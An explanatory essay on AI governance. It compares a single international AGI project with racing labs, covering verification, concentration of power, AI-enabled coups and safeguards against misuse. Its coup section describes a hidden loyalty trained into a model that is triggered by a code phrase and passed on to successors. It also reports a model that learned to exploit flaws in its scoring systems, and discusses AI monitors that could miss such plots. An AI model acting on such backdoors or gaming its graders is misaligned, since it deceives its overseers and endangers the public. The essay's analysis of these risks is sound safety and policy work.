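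The project might cheat by showing inspectors an older model and hiding a better one, so inspectors would also have to account for the site's computing power. Before training each new model, the project could also announce what it expected the model to be able to do. An unexpected jump in ability would then lead to questions even if the project had broken no rule.

Someone would still have to inspect the methods, since a model trained dangerously can pass its tests. Foreign auditors could live on site and send out only reports that both sides had read and approved. This would protect the methods fairly well, but outside governments would have to trust a few isolated people whose conclusions they couldn't check, and the approval process might become censorship. The project could reduce this problem by publishing its safety findings, its rules for stopping and its reasons for thinking each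 model safe, leaving out only the details of its methods.

A single project can safely reveal more than a company in a race can. If the halt works, the single project has nearly all the chips available for frontier research, so a covert project that learned a few of its methods would still be slow. The single project could give up some secrecy to keep other countries in the agreement, because it would lose far more of its lead if they started racing again.

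Cooperation doesn't require complete secrecy. Kokotajlo points out in his interview with Rodriguez and Cox that American and Soviet officials planned the war against Germany together while Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project. The two governments didn't trust each other, but they shared an enemy and talked constantly. Countries that feared a misaligned superintelligence might also cooperate, and some spying might reassure them by confirming what the project had told them.

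No test or audit could show what the project's owners would do with a superintelligence. Even if foreign experts confirmed that the newest model was as weak as promised, their governments still wouldn't know whose orders its successor would follow.

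## Who holds power under each strategy

An aligned superintelligence would do what its owners wanted, so the outcome for everyone else would depend on who owned it. Larsen and his co-authors expect that a secret race would leave a tiny group in command of the world's only superintelligences for some months, even if alignment succeeded. The systems would offer this group options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The leaders of a single project could be in the same position for longer, because the halt would have removed their competitors.

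nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23% that control of the future falls to a group of fewer than 25 people, provided that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys its controllers. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points. The figures rest largely on gut estimates, but the reason for the difference is plausible. A company has a government above it that can notice its growing power and stop it. A government that runs the project itself has only its own legislature, courts, officials and soldiers to restrain it.

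### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

No ruler can seize a country alone. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Citizens obstructed the troops, some soldiers were deliberately slow to carry out their orders, and within three hours 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove the need for such cooperation. The simplest is for leaders to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them. In Seoul, robots built to follow the president's orders would have carried them out without delay. A government could make these replacements gradually and legally, and defend each one as a way to save money or lives.

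A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than people at hacking, persuasion, military planning and weapons design. The group might discredit its opponents, win elections and take over institutions long before it needed force. Both main strategies create this danger, because a single project would have a long lead and racing companies keep their best models to themselves.

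The third way is to train a hidden loyalty into a model. Someone who controls the training could teach it to behave normally until it received a signal, such as a code phrase or a constitutional crisis, and then to serve that person. If the model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. An army might test robots that ran on one of these models, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and whoever planted the loyalty would then not need to recruit any generals.

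Researchers have built models with hidden aims to test whether others could find them. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a model had learned to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers. Three teams that could examine its weights and training data discovered this, while a fourth that could only send it questions did not. This suggests that inspectors with full access have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden aim. But a real conspirator would hide the evidence more carefully and might control what inspectors could see.

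### One Western project or several

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson examined the case for merging the Western developers and how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Merging would end much of the racing between Western companies, but also some useful competition, which now gives them reasons to examine each other's models, publish safety research and sell safer products. A merger might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause, but China could respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. And if American leaders had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

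A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best security. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder and might start earlier. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think merging projects would do more to keep AI away from weaker groups, such as terrorists, than from China.

Their main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. With no Western competitors left, few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems cheaply, so everyone else would have worse AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project far more easily than several. Laws could require it to sell access and submit to oversight, but unlike competition, those laws would only work if the project's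 leaders obeyed them, and they might not once they were powerful enough.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging is probably harmful, though they are very uncertain. Their conclusion depends partly on putting the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people believe. Someone who shares Lifland's or Kokotajlo's estimates might accept a much greater concentration of power in return for more time.

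They were also considering a merger without a halt. If China verifiably stopped, several of their worries about racing would no longer apply, but their worry about power would grow because the project would have no serious competitor anywhere.

They think the quality of the arrangements matters more than the number of projects. A single project could, for example, do only pretraining and safety testing, while several companies adapted its models and sold access to them. This would spread commercial power but do less about hidden loyalties, since a loyalty that survived the companies' later training would reach all their products.

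### Power in a few private companies

A race among a few leading labs also concentrates power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that after a secret race, only a few companies might have huge numbers of superintelligences and might be able to destroy their competitors. They would also have a pressing reason to do so, because their competitors would otherwise catch up.

Company leaders answer to boards and shareholders, whom the public doesn't elect, while a government project at least belongs to a state with elections, courts and a constitution. This is a good reason to doubt that private ownership alone protects the public. But officials can keep a secret project's decisions from voters and most legislators, so those institutions can do little to check them.

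The government is the strongest check on a company, but that check fails if the two work together. nonplus considers the two largest routes to extreme concentration of power to be an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. In a leading-lab race, a president trying to form such an alliance would have to win over a company whose executives might refuse or warn others, whereas in a purely national project the president would already be in charge.

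Hadshar and Davidson suggest ways to stop a leading company from becoming too dominant. The government could make it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. These rules would limit the company's power, but they would also shorten the lead it was supposed to use for safety.

| | Halt with a single project | Leading-lab race | Many continue in the open | Nobody continues |
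|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders | The national government, or member governments by vote | Company boards and shareholders | Company boards, under national regulators | No frontier project has leaders, but governments appoint inspectors |
| Who can see the model's instructions | Cleared staff and inspectors | Company staff, and the public if the company publishes them | Anyone | No new frontier models exist, and old ones keep their present rules |
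| Who can stop a deployment | The project's board or the governments behind it | Executives, or a government willing to intervene | The company or its regulator | Governments forbid all new frontier models |
| What happens to countries left out | They depend on what the members share | They depend on what companies sell and governments let them export | They can use published methods if they can get chips | They fall no further behind at the frontier |

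According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the intelligence explosion were large enough. People in Brazil or Nigeria might then live under decisions made in Washington by officials they couldn't vote for. A multinational project would give some other countries a say, but with nine founding members it would still leave out most of the world.

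### The dispute over *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project hopes to prevent this by letting many companies catch up and making them publish how they train their models. Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the British government and Google DeepMind, fears that the plan would make governments too powerful. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his argument that state power enabled more of the horrors of the past than commerce did. A repressive government could exploit monitors on data centres' networks and the power to shut down 90% of training compute. He adds that the inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal, and would do little to catch governments that abuse their powers at home.

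Krier has worried about weak governments as well. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argued that the state in a free society could use AGI for surveillance and control, or could lose its legitimacy to private groups that AGI had made more powerful. Krier would rather rely on trial and error and on competing institutions, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons.

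The plan's authors reply that an American president already has most of the powers Krier fears. The government can see into data centres, take control of companies under the Defense Production Act and block the release of models with export controls. They think the monitors would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what Washington can already see. They also point out that companies would remain private. Two days after publishing the reply, they softened its tone and withdrew two of their accusations that Krier had misrepresented them.

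Monitors probably wouldn't reveal much to the American government that it can't find out now, but the plan would make it easier for a president to act against an AI company. A president who used emergency powers to do that today could face lawsuits and a political fight. Under the plan, inspectors and shutdown procedures would already be in place, so he could act faster and with less opposition. Publishing the research would help expose a hidden loyalty or a secret exception to the rules. It wouldn't stop a president who abused his power openly, and Kokotajlo conceded in the interview that transparency wouldn't be enough against a would-be dictator.

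He would add other protections, including honest AI advisers for voters, limits on AI persuasion, and a citizens' dividend so that people kept some economic power after losing their jobs. Some of the technology could help either voters or a ruler. For example, reliable lie detectors might help voters question politicians, but a ruler could also use them to find disloyal officials.

Other critics have called the plan's chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten says this exaggerates what regulation requires, and repeats a Washington insider's complaint that people in Silicon Valley treat obvious rules as if only a world dictatorship could enforce them. A government would learn very little about ordinary people from a register of specialised chips. Monitors inside data centres need more care, because customers' private conversations may pass through the same buildings. The plan would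 keep those conversations private, but a later government could change that.

The plan also gives too little detail on how governments would settle disagreements. One critic of the AI Futures Project points out that it proposes no procedure for deciding what to ban when the United States and China disagree, other than destroying each other's data centres. A powerful government could get its way by threatening such an attack.

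### Agreements that keep dictators in power

Some people worry that a deal with China would make its dictatorship permanent. If the deal eventually let each government use superintelligence as it liked within its own territory, a ruler might never again need soldiers, officials or a successor. If the deal also divided up space, that ruler or his heirs could control enormous numbers of future people.

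Publishing research adds to this worry because it would give China American methods. Kokotajlo calls that a serious concession, though he thinks the deal could preserve an American advantage in computing power. Chinese citizens couldn't vote out the people who trained their government's models, even though they could read how the training was done.

It is still hard to compare a deal with a race. China's government might lose a race and have less power over the future, or win and extend its rule to everyone. A deal makes a global dictatorship less likely, but may make a lasting dictatorship over part of the world more likely. Kokotajlo claims only that power would be less concentrated under his group's Plan A than under the other plans for continuing AI development that the group considered. He would like power to be less concentrated than it is today, but doesn't promise that.

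An indefinite halt avoids much of this problem while it lasts. A dictator with today's AI can watch people more closely, but he still needs many of them to run the country and fight for him. Dictators also die, and their successors sometimes change course. A halt that exempted a single project would preserve these limits only until the project built AI that could replace the people a dictator needs. The agreement would therefore need to settle beforehand who could use such AI and for what.

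### Safeguards inside a classified project

Outsiders can investigate an ordinary company, sue it and hire its former employees. A classified project would need safeguards that work without public access.

Multinational control is one of the more promising safeguards against misuse, because an American president can't dismiss a French or Japanese official. If foreign members had cleared staff on site, full access to training records and real voting power, they could detect or block quiet misuse. Foreign members would have much less protection against the host government openly seizing the machines. The members might also agree to misuse AI against countries outside the project.

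Splitting authority can work in complete secrecy. American missile crews need more than one officer to carry out a launch, so one rogue officer can't launch alone. But these rules don't restrain the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. To guard against its own head of government, an AI project would have to give some authority to people that leader couldn't dismiss, such as foreign members or appointees of Congress. It could also train its models to refuse orders that hadn't come through the proper channels, though whoever controlled the next round of training could remove that refusal.

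A project could publish its models' rules even if it kept its methods secret. The rules might forbid the models to help anyone defy a court, cancel an election or spy illegally on opponents. Staff would then know what counted as a violation. The public still couldn't tell whether the models followed the rules, or whether a president had secretly ordered the models to obey him in a constitutional crisis. Auditors with security clearances could check, provided they had the weights and training data and reported to more than one branch of government, but the public would have to trust their findings.

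Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers, so that if one supplier's models had a hidden loyalty, the other suppliers' models could still resist. This fits a world with several developers, but a single project would be the only source of the most capable models. The armed forces could use older models from other companies to monitor the project's systems, but these weaker models might miss a well-hidden plot.

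Whistleblowing would change the most. An employee of an ordinary company can take a warning to a regulator or, at some legal risk, to the press. An employee of a classified project could go to prison for giving secret information to a journalist. American intelligence employees can instead report an urgent concern to an inspector general, who is supposed to see that it reaches Congress.

That system was tested in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Lawmakers learned that it existed, demanded it and received it about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. A six-week delay could be too long during an intelligence explosion. A classified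 AI project would need to let employees go straight to cleared members of Congress, or to inspectors from the project's foreign members, without needing permission from anyone the president could dismiss.
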